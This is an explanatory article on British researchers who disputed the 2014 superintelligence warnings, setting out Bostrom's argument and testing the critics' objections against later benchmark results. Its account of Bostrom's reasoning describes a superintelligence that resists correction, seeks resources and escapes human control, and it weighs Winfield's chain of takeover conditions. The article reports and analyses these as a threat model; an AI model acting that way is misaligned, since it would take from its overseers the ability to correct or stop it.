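# British AI researchers and roboticists who rejected superintelligence warnings, 2014 to 2021

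## What were the warnings of 2014, and who in Britain rejected them?

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several other well-known people warned that superintelligence could one day end human control of the future. A superintelligence would be a machine intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Only narrow AI existed at the time, in systems that engineers had built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing chess. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), falls between the two and would be able to do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can.

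Between 2014 and 2021, a number of senior AI researchers and roboticists working in Britain publicly rejected these warnings. Several also advised Parliament on AI. Two of the people they disagreed with, Hawking at Cambridge and Bostrom at Oxford, also worked in Britain.

### Three warnings in eight months

The first warning appeared in the Independent newspaper at the start of May, while the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. Stephen Hawking signed the article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history". Robohub, a website for roboticists, linked to the article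 on 11 May under the heading *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI*.

Most of the article is less sensational than that phrase. The four scientists began with near-term dangers such as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. They then discussed economic upheaval before looking further ahead. They knew of no physical law that would stop matter from computing better than a human brain does. They also cited the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 conjecture, known as the intelligence explosion, that an AI able to improve its own design would do so repeatedly and soon far surpass people. The writer Vernor Vinge called this the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines surpass people and the future stops being predictable, but the critics often used the word for the whole set of warnings.

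Hawking and his co-authors said an explosive transition was possible and asked for research, but they gave no dates or probabilities. They argued that if an alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would simply promise to leave the lights on. Yet only a handful of non-profit institutes, they said, were doing serious work on AI's long-term risks. They named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge as one of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

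Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out that summer. Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended it, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, including $1.5 million for a centre that Bostrom would direct. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. He credited Bostrom with raising the standard of a subject that had mostly been covered in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books, but thought the book was short on practical proposals.

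The shortest warning reached the most people. On 2 December Hawking gave the BBC an interview about the new system that Intel had built to help him speak, with predictive software from the British company Swiftkey. When asked about the basic form of AI it used, he warned that a full version of the technology "could spell the end of the human race". He expected such an AI to redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also quoted Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat".

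Within days, the press had found people who disagreed. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), an AFP news report, quoted Tony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, who thought full AI was many decades away and certainly would not arrive in his lifetime. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, said evolution had given people a motivation to survive, which he considered essential to AI and very hard to build in. Imperial College London, in a notice titled *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking*, described Shanahan, its own AI professor, as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. Bostrom told AFP that the threat was not immediate, but he expected machine intelligence to overtake biological intelligence eventually and saw "significant existential risks" in the transition.

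### Bostrom's argument

Hawking gave very little reasoning for his conclusion in the interview. The reasoning is in Bostrom's book and, on Brundage's account, is roughly as follows.

1. Researchers may well build human-level AI this century. Bostrom thought there was a fairly sizeable chance of it by about 2050, and he allowed that it might come considerably sooner or much later.
2. Human level is not a natural stopping place. People can copy and edit software, and they can give it more memory and faster processors. Once an AI can do AI research, its own improvements help it to make further ones, and an intelligence explosion may follow.
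3. One project might then pull so far ahead of its rivals that its system could pursue its goals on a global scale.
4. Those goals need not be good ones. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. There is no contradiction in a mind as able as Einstein's whose only aim is to count blades of grass.
5. Very different final goals call for some of the same means: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence". A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and people would lose control of it.

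In this argument, carelessness could cause the harm even without malice. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gave the example of an AI instructed to keep humans safe and happy, which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom called catastrophe the default outcome, the one to expect unless designers take great care over the goals they give such a system. Much of his book is about what that care would involve and why many of the obvious precautions would fail.

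The claim about self-improvement has a simple mathematical form. Bostrom wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first, human developers supply nearly all the effort. Past what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system supplies most of it. If the effort is then proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, because each gain speeds up the next. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which nobody had measured in 2014.

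Researchers outside Britain raised objections on this point early, and Brundage collected them. The economist Robin Hanson saw intelligence as a large collection of separate mental skills, with no single place to improve it, so he could not see how one project would outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who worked through the book in detail, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suspected that complexity might one day limit AI, as it may limit human intelligence. Bostrom himself did not rule out a slow transition. Brundage concluded that the book hardly settled the matter but had shown an intelligence explosion to be possible enough to deserve research.

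### The critics

Joanna Bryson was a Reader (roughly a tenured associate professor) in computer science at the University of Bath who studied both artificial and natural intelligence. At the Oxford Martin School on 13 May 2014, before Bostrom's book was out, she asked whether AI was an existential threat and, if so, when. She answered in *Containing the intelligence explosion* (Bryson, 2014) that an intelligence explosion had been under way since the invention of writing, and that it was an explosion of human culture. She was blunter in the Observer the following February, in *Artificial intelligence can scientists stop negative outcomes* (2015), where she said she disliked hearing that AI was "going to take over", because AI makes people smarter and is wrongly thought of as alien.

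"British" here means working in Britain, which Bryson did for only part of the period. She comes from Milwaukee and has held British citizenship since 2007. In *Biographies*, a set of notes on her own career, she dates her time at Bath from 2002 to 2019 and her present chair, at the Hertie School in Berlin, from 1 February 2020. She spent 2015–16 on sabbatical at Princeton and, according to her old Bath home page, *Joanna J Bryson*, still lived there afterwards, working for Bath remotely at 40% time. She is included among the critics because of her Bath post and her part in British policy, but what she wrote from 2020 onwards she wrote in Germany.

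Alan Winfield, an engineer, worked on safety-critical systems in industry before returning to academic life, and he co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. He was a professor at the University of the West of England, and by 2017 his title was professor of robot ethics. He told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that he was probably the only one in the world (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2017). His first contribution to the debate was a blog post of 28 July 2014. *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (Winfield, 2014) tried to work out how much energy it would take to produce such a machine by artificial evolution. An article in the Observer followed in August. He and Bryson already knew each other's views well, and both had helped draft the Principles of Robotics, a short ethical code that came out of a meeting of two British research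 councils in 2010.

Margaret Boden was the senior figure among them. She trained in medicine, philosophy and psychology, joined the University of Sussex in 1965 as a lecturer in philosophy, and became founding dean of its School of Cognitive and Computing Studies and later Research Professor of Cognitive Science. In *Human-level AI*, a public lecture on 19 June 2015, Boden (2015) said that AGI was not on the horizon and might never come. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutes that Hawking and his co-authors had commended a year earlier, hosted the lecture. The writer Calum Chace, who attended, recalled in *Professor Margaret Boden's talk* that she insisted AGI was feasible in principle. Boden died on 18 July 2025 (Academia Europaea, *Margaret Boden*), aged 88 (University of Sussex, *Obituary*, 2025).

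Nigel Shadbolt was professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton and had founded the Open Data Institute with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. He made his best-known remark on the subject in the same month as Boden's lecture: "The danger is not artificial intelligence, it's natural stupidity." The American website HotAir reposted it in *Will the machines ever rise up?* (2015).

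Noel Sharkey, professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, had the largest public audience of the five because of his years as a judge on the BBC television series *Robot Wars*. When he joined the argument over superintelligence, he was already concerned about a different danger, autonomous weapons. He had campaigned against them since 2007 and helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009.

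Four others appear less often in what follows:

- Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, told readers of *New Scientist* that Hawking had erred, in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (2014).
- Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher with a chair at Sheffield, took up Musk's fears in June 2015 in the Guardian's *How to Prevent Creeping Artificial Intelligence Becoming Creepy*.
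- Alan Bundy, professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh, saw the threat in machines that are too dumb: Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*.
- Yorick Wilks, a pioneer of computer processing of language, traced the revival of the idea in Bostrom's book partly to science fiction in a lecture at Gresham College in London: Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*.

Bishop and Bundy both open by quoting Hawking's BBC interview. That was understandable, since the public had heard the warning there, but a few spoken sentences are easier to argue against than Bostrom's chain of reasoning.

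### Where the critics differed

The critics held different views. Boden and Bishop doubted that machines would reach human level, and Shadbolt stressed how much existing algorithms could not do. Winfield, Lawrence and Bryson were more concerned to deny that AI would escape its makers' control. Sharkey and Bundy thought other dangers were more urgent. Several of them held more than one of these views. When an interviewer asked about robots taking over, Boden (2018), in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, gave two reasons for not expecting it: they would not be intelligent enough, and "they won't want to", because machines do not want anything.

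Not all of the critics called the danger imaginary. Shadbolt said that people could "of course" build systems that are an existential threat, and denied only that such systems would turn on anyone of their own volition. Boden conceded that a machine might solve a problem in a way that does not suit the people who set it, a concern similar to Armstrong's worry about the concrete coffins.

It matters which of these objections a critic is making. Brundage complained in 2015 that many newspaper rebuttals treated the limitations of current AI as a sufficient answer, even though Bostrom had allowed that superintelligence might be decades away and had argued that the safety problem was hard enough to need those decades. The objection that superintelligence is a long way off therefore answers him only if the safety work can safely wait. The claims that AI will never improve itself out of control,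 or never have aims that conflict with ours, are much stronger, because if either is true, the danger Bostrom described does not arise however capable the machines become.

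## Why did Boden, Shadbolt and Bishop think machines would not reach human-level intelligence?

In Bostrom's argument, somebody must build human-level AI before anything else can happen. Boden, Shadbolt and Bishop all doubted that first step, though with very different degrees of confidence. Boden thought human-level AI was possible in principle but unlikely ever to arrive. Shadbolt thought nobody yet knew how to build it. Bishop thought no computer program could ever do everything a human mind does.

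### Boden: possible, but too difficult and too expensive

Boden called the singularity nonsense because researchers were nowhere near the general intelligence that it presupposes. She spent her career explaining the mind in computational terms, and she accepted the idea of a thinking machine. There is "nothing magical about the mind/brain", she said in *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, a 2016 Oxford University Press interview. She thought the mind works on scientific principles that a computer could conceivably simulate, and that an AI that equalled human intelligence could probably surpass it too.

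Boden's objection was practical. She said that more computing power and data storage would certainly come, but would not be enough without powerful ideas. She thought researchers would first need a full theory of how every part of the human mind works, which nobody has. The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s had wanted a single system that combined vision, language, learning, creativity and motor control and could apply them to any problem. Most of their successors had given up that aim for specialised work, which produced many separate, very narrow intelligences. *An artificial threat?* (2016), a review of her book in Physics World, reported her view that a general system would almost certainly have to combine several rival approaches to AI, and probably new ones as well. In *General intelligence as the Holy Grail* (2018), a chapter of her short introduction to the subject, she still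 found AGI "highly elusive" despite the growth in computer power.

Boden said in Dublin in September 2017 that she doubted AGI would come this century, and she called a forecast of 2030 "nonsense" (O'Connell, 2017, *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*). In January 2018 she said she would not be surprised if no AI ever became more intelligent than people across the board (Bealing, 2018, *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*). She added that many of her colleagues in AI thought she was "nuts" to say so.

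Much of this rests on the claim that human-level AI needs a complete theory of human psychology. Copying the human mind would require one, but a project to match what people can do might succeed by other means. In 2016, for example, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after learning from records of human games and from playing against itself, without anyone first explaining how a Go master thinks. Boden accepted that its new moves were creative but did not conclude that other abilities might be achieved the same way.

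She told Bealing that recent advances were "technical rather than theoretical", since computers had only just become powerful enough to exploit ideas from the 1980s. She meant this as a reason for caution, but much of the later progress came in that way, from neural networks with some new designs and far more data and computing power. The expense did not stop it either. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

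### Relevance, the semantic web and computer vision

In her Cambridge lecture of June 2015, Boden named three obstacles to human-level machine intelligence. One was relevance, the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts matter to a situation without checking them all. She described it as a conceptual version of the frame problem, which researchers first ran into when they tried to give robots their knowledge as a list of logical statements.

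Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to the sitting room. Its program contains facts about the house and a rule for each action. The rule for carrying places the object in the new room, but it doesn't determine whether the kettle is still hot or the walls are still cream. A programmer can add a statement that carrying a cup leaves the walls unchanged, and another for the kettle. But with 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 of these statements. Most of them can be avoided if the program assumes that everything stays the same unless a rule changes it.

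It is harder to decide which facts the robot should take into account. It should go slowly because the cup is full, and the dog asleep in the doorway matters too, but the colour of the cup makes no difference unless the visitor asked for the blue one. If the robot has to examine every fact before it can ignore it, it may never set off, yet people pick out the few that matter with no apparent effort.

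Chace recorded the examples that Boden gave her audience. If a young man can pick 30 pounds of blackberries in a day and a young woman can pick 20, how many will they pick on a trip together? Boden said an AI would answer 50, whereas adults smile and suggest a good deal less, because they draw on knowledge that isn't in the question. She also repeated her granddaughter's joke that two robbers in an underwear shop are "a pair of nickers", which only works if the listener connects a slang word for thieves with a word for underwear. Her granddaughter did not understand the joke, and Boden thought that no AI could either. Some of the audience were unconvinced.

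Chatbots can now handle questions like these without searching a list of facts. They run on a type of neural network called a transformer. For each word in a passage, the network calculates how much weight to give the other words available to it, and training adjusts this calculation until the network predicts text well. The network still processes everything it is given, but this takes so little computation that it is no longer the main difficulty. This is a practical way round the frame problem, but it does not provide the theory of relevance that Boden thought necessary.

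Boden's second obstacle was the lack of a semantic web. This was Tim Berners-Lee's plan to label the contents of web pages so that software could process what they mean, for example by marking whether "Bath" on a page is a city or a tub. Nobody has built it on the scale he imagined. Language models learned from ordinary, mostly unlabelled text instead, so the semantic web turned out to be unnecessary.

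At the lecture, Boden said that computer vision systems could recognise animal faces only from the front, and several people answered that Google's and Facebook's could do so from any angle. She set a harder test in her 2018 British Academy interview, saying that no system could see what was so special about David Beckham's 1996 goal from inside his own half, or find the language to describe it. General-purpose models can now describe images fluently, but this does not prove that they see as reliably as people do.

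### Do language programs understand anything?

Some programs were already writing football reports by then, but Boden said that they "don't understand language at all", because they used canned phrases or relied on statistics about which words tend to appear together. Her remark about statistics roughly describes the basic training of later language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. She was wrong about how far this method could go. She had told Bealing that it was "sheer fantasy" to imagine a machine conversing "in a rich and subtle way" with an intelligent and educated human.

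By 2025, Pothos and Widdows could start *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* from the premise that chatbots can "do" language apparently as well as people, and ask whether that makes them intelligent. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. Persuasion is only one part of conversation, and a system can win an argument without being subtle. Even so, few people who use these systems would now say the conversation Boden described is impossible.

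Boden also doubted that machines would understand what they said. She asked her Dublin audience to imagine a robot nanny watching *Bambi* with a child when Bambi's mother is shot. The robot might say that it is only a story, but she thought the words would have no meaning for it. If a machine can say the right thing and still understand nothing, no improvement in what it says can prove her wrong. But her claim then gives no basis for predicting what the machine will be able to do, which is what matters for Bostrom's argument.

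### Shadbolt and the "slivers of smart behaviour"

Shadbolt doubted that machines would reach human-level intelligence because of how the successful systems worked. In the Guardian in January 2015, he said that AI had produced "slivers of smart behaviour" and that nobody knew how to make it general. That June, according to HotAir, he complained that brilliant scientists and entrepreneurs spoke as if general intelligence were only two decades away. He said that anyone who looked through the algorithms would realise "how much they are not doing".

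Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits his description. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters and that was useless outside chess.

IBM's Watson, which won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had a wider range because the clues could be about anything. It searched a large store of text for possible answers and ranked them with many separate scoring methods. It could also make mistakes that no human contestant would, such as answering "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities".

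DeepMind's Atari player is a harder case for Shadbolt. It received the screen's pixels and the score, and learned by trial and error to play games such as Breakout and Space Invaders. DeepMind used the same learning method throughout but trained a fresh network for each game, so skills did not carry over from one game to the next, although HotAir's report gave the impression that they did. Each trained player was a sliver in Shadbolt's sense, but the method was not, because DeepMind's researchers had put no knowledge of any particular game into it. They fairly described the work as "baby steps" towards AGI.

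Nobody yet knew whether a general learning method would produce a general system if it had broad enough material to learn from. Over the following decade AI companies trained single networks on text about almost everything, and the same network could then translate, write programs and answer questions about law, without anyone having first worked out how to build generality. Shadbolt was right about the systems of 2015 and right that nobody knew how to build a general one, but this turned out to be weak evidence about how long it would take to find a method that worked.

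### How general are the systems of 2026?

The strongest evidence comes from tests that give one general-purpose model unfamiliar work. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the test of the same name, a set of small game-like environments without instructions. A system has to discover the rules and the goal, and people can solve every environment. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports the latest score and Epoch's decision to declare the tier saturated.

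METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can finish. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) published its current method in *Time Horizon 1.1* and its later measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
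|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, best score | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best score | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |

Epoch corrected its problem set between the two mathematics scores, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections do not explain a change that large. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved both September results. A system that does research-level mathematics and also works out the rules of unfamiliar games is more than a collection of slivers. The time horizons also bear on relevance, because a model cannot finish a programming job that would take a person two working days unless it can usually tell which of a great many details matter.

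There are still gaps. METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable, its tasks are mostly software work, and its readings are based on models succeeding only half the time. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up used for every company's models. It scored 99.9% on the same day with context-management features designed by OpenAI, which affect what information stays available to the model during a long task. The difference suggests that the model still relies partly on the engineering around it to keep track of relevant information. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra is AGI. None of the three tests involves motor control, which Boden saw as part of a single, integrated intelligence.

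Some well-known researchers still doubt that language models lead to human-level AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, calls them "not a viable path", according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026). He has long argued that text teaches a system too little about how the physical world behaves, but he expects other methods to do better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was about ten years away in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*.

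Forecasts are spread over more than twenty years. In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the more demanding "first general AI system". In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, in 2047. Under the institute's strict definition, an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

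Boden could therefore still be right to doubt that AGI will arrive this century, but these experts give that view about a one in five chance. She may also prove right that 2030 was too early, though "nonsense" was too strong a word for that prediction.

### Bishop's argument that computation is not enough

Bishop conceded more to Hawking than the other two did. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a chapter that grew out of a March 2015 essay, he accepted that if a program could reproduce every aspect of the human mind, AI that designed better AI would eventually run away from us, but he denied that a program could do this. The history of AI had already made him suspicious, and he borrowed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison that a monkey climbing a tree gets a little nearer the moon but will never reach it by climbing. His main argument, however, is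 that the nature of computation prevents computers from having understanding, consciousness or mathematical insight.

Bishop followed the American philosopher John Searle in arguing that computers cannot understand. In Searle's "Chinese room", a man who knows no Chinese uses a rule book that pairs strings of Chinese characters with suitable replies. His replies convince people outside that he speaks Chinese, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer likewise manipulates symbols by their shape, which alone can never supply their meaning. Bishop thought this applied equally to deep learning. In 2012 a Google network had learned to pick out cats from 10 million unlabelled images, but other researchers then found that a change too small for a person to see could make such networks misclassify a picture.

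The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed connecting the room to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols had some link with the things they stand for. Bishop rejected this too. He thought that meaning depends on having a living body with needs of its own, which a program does not gain by being bolted onto "a conventional tin can robot".

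His argument about consciousness is his own, and he named it "Dancing with Pixies". It runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a robot has a conscious experience because its computer runs a certain program on a certain input.
2. Over a limited time and with the input fixed, that run is just a sequence of states, one after another.
3. A rock also passes through a sequence of physical states that never exactly repeats. Somebody can match the rock's first state with the program's first state, the second with the second, and so on to the end.
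4. Under that matching the rock goes through the same computation, so it must have the same experience, and so must a cup of tea and everything else.

Bishop assumed that nearly everyone would reject the conclusion and would therefore have to reject the supposition. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers, one of the critics he named, objected that running a program requires more than going through one sequence of states. The system must also be one that would have responded correctly to different input, which a rock would not have done. Bishop answered that what the program would have done, but did not do, cannot affect what the robot feels now.

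Boden thought nobody was in a position to settle this dispute. She told Oxford University Press that researchers could model attention, deliberation and other kinds of information processing called consciousness, and to some extent already had. But it is a mystery how even humans can have felt experience, so nobody can say whether a computer could have it.

The argument from mathematical insight comes from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could follow. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system F strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence G(F) that F cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G(F) is true, and can therefore do something that F cannot. Since F could be any such system, he concluded that human insight is not a computation.

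Critics reply that what the mathematician can really see is a conditional:

if F is consistent, then G(F) is true.

F can prove that conditional too. To get any further, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F were a complete description of his own reasoning, it would be enormously complicated and might contain errors, so he would have no way of knowing that it was consistent. Bishop admitted that other writers had criticised these arguments "extensively and vociferously". In *Will AI Succeed?*, William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, notes that mathematicians accept the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No proof that computers cannot match human intelligence has won comparable acceptance, so he sees no logical reason to expect them to fall short.

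### Does the "humanity gap" limit what machines can do?

Even if Bishop is right about understanding and consciousness, it does not follow that machines are safe. The system in the Chinese room performs perfectly, so the argument gives no reason to think that a machine without understanding will do worse than a person with it. Dancing with Pixies is about what a machine feels and has no bearing on what it can do. Only the argument from Gödel concerns an ability, mathematical reasoning, and machines have done well at it. The FrontierMath results do not refute Penrose, whose claim is about what computation could achieve in principle, but they do show that computers, despite whatever they lack, can solve problems that take professional mathematicians great effort.

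In The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*, in December 2014, Bishop predicted that there would always be a "humanity gap". Because of this gap, he argued, a human working with any given AI would always be more powerful than that AI on its own, and this would prevent the runaway explosion Hawking warned of.

Bishop's prediction that a person working with an AI will always outperform the AI alone is hard to defend. In chess, strong players with computers could outplay computers alone for some years after Deep Blue, but programs are now so far ahead that a human partner who overrules one usually makes the move worse. More seriously, his conclusion would not follow even if the prediction were true. Suppose a person working alone scores 100 for ability, an AI scores 1,000, and the two together score 1,001. The pair still outperforms the AI, as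 Bishop predicted, but the AI is ten times as capable as the person.

Bishop (2020) was more definite in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*. He saw enormous strides over seven decades in machines that do particular clever things, but "almost no progress" towards machines that apply knowledge from one domain in another. His technical reason was that neural networks represent things as points in a mathematical space, where any two points have a distance between them, but many things in the world have no natural order or distance. He gave the example of "banana" and "door", which have no natural ordering.

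Language models have such a space too, usually with thousands of dimensions. They learn where to put "banana" and "door" in it from how people use words, so no natural ordering is needed. To support his case, Bishop quoted François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, on how little deep learning could do beyond smoothly mapping one set of data onto another. Chollet also devised the original ARC test, which measures how well a system copes with problems it has not met before. Scores on the latest version are about the most direct test available of Bishop's claim of "almost no progress", and they contradict it. His claim that computers understand nothing at all is unaffected, for the same reason Boden's was.

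Bishop thought machines could be dangerous without understanding anything. In April 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of an out-of-print book about flies to $23,698,655.93. Bishop called this sort of failure "Artificial Stupidity" and feared the same thing happening between unsupervised armed systems. He concluded that current AI already posed a real existential threat, even without superhuman intelligence. But if a machine that understands nothing can endanger humanity by being stupid, a lack of understanding would not make a very capable machine safe either.

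## Why did Winfield, Lawrence and Bryson doubt that AI would improve itself beyond human control?

Bostrom's argument requires that somebody build human-level AI, and that the AI then improve itself and escape human control. Alan Winfield thought too many unlikely things would have to happen in a row. Neil Lawrence thought the world was too unpredictable for a machine to become as powerful as Bostrom imagined. Joanna Bryson accepted that there was an intelligence explosion but thought it was human civilisation.

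### Winfield's five conditions

Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, told readers of the Observer that the "doomsayers" were wrong. In his view the danger depends on a chain of conditions that must all hold. He listed them in a later book chapter, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*:

1. People succeed in building human-level AI.
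2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It then succeeds in improving itself until it is superintelligent.
4. The superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". He did not expect robots to be smarter than people even by 2049. Like Boden, he thought faster computers alone would not make them so, just as 150,000 tons of marble do not make a cathedral without a design and the skill to carry it out.

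He thought it very unlikely that an AI would come to understand itself well enough to redesign itself. An AI as clever as most people would fail, he argued, because it would need to know everything its design team knew and also have some insight the team had missed. But engineers improve neural networks without being able to explain most of what happens inside them. They change the design or the training and measure whether the result is better. An AI could work in the same way, building a better successor without fully understanding itself or changing its own program.

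Winfield's doubt about self-improvement is more serious. He saw no reason why it should be easy, and thought it more logical to suppose that each increase in intelligence would be harder than the last, which would slow further improvement. Bostrom called the difficulty of improving a system its recalcitrance. The table applies his formula to a system that starts with an intelligence of 1 and supplies effort equal to its intelligence. The units are arbitrary.

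| How the difficulty grows | Intelligence after 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| With the square root of intelligence | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| In proportion to intelligence | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| With the square of intelligence | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Improvement gets harder in every row except the top one, and none of those rows shows an explosion. On these assumptions, Winfield was right that increasing difficulty would slow self-improvement. However, a more capable system may also bring in more money and computers, so that effort grows faster than intelligence. If effort grows with the square of intelligence while difficulty grows in proportion to it, growth is exponential again. Winfield had no measurements of effort or difficulty.

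### How improbable is a chain of five conditions?

Winfield did not give probabilities for his conditions. If they are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all five hold is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

If each of the five links in the chain has an 80% probability, the probability of the whole chain is about 33%. At 10% each, it is one in 100,000. The length of the chain is therefore very little guide to how likely the outcome is until somebody has defended a probability for each link.

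The conditions are also not independent. Failing to pull the plug must be much more likely once a superintelligence is already taking resources and, if Bostrom is right, has reason to resist people. It seems unlikely when considered alone because people can switch off almost any machine today.

Several of the conditions may also share a common cause. Suppose intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to engineer, and each condition has a 90% chance of holding if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each condition alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance that all five hold is now about 30%, because if one holds, the others probably do too.

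A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Human researchers might keep improving AI until it was superintelligent, even if it never understood or rewrote itself, and it would be just as dangerous. A 3% risk is also not small when the outcome is human extinction. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to about 240 million expected deaths. Winfield could fairly answer that the 3% comes from made-up inputs, but any lower figure would also depend on made-up inputs.

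The physicist Michael Nielsen had done a similar calculation more carefully three years earlier. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided the singularity into three events. A is human-level AI within 100 years, B is rapid and repeated self-improvement by that AI, and C is a transformation of the world beyond recognition. Since C requires B and B requires A,

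p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

The events need not be independent, because "given A" and "given B" mean that each probability already assumes the earlier event has happened. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could defend a probability of 10% to 90% for A, the same for B given A, and 20% to 90% for C given B. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives just over 70%. For people with more moderate views, the range was roughly 1% to 50%.

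Nielsen defended the low ends by arguing that nobody had the deep insight into how thought works needed to put the chance of human-level AI within a century at 1%. One reader objected that the same reasoning could give a respectable probability to any fantasy, such as a teapot in orbit. Nielsen replied that we know a teapot orbiting Saturn is wildly improbable because very few spacecraft have gone there and engineers would have noticed the extra weight. Confident disbelief needs evidence of that kind, and Winfield had some for his claim that self-improvement gets harder, but much less for his claim that an AI could not learn how it itself works.

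His form of argument was still in use in 2024, when Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* opened with the claim that "a lot has to go consistently and infallibly wrong" before the predicted catastrophe can happen.

### Is superintelligence like faster-than-light travel?

About three weeks after his first article, Winfield published *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), in which he accused those who worried about superintelligence of "privileging the hypothesis". This is the fallacy of singling out one hypothesis for attention before any evidence has set it apart from countless others, like a detective who picks a name from the telephone book and asks whether that person could have committed the murder. The phrase comes from the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had himself been warning about superintelligence for years.

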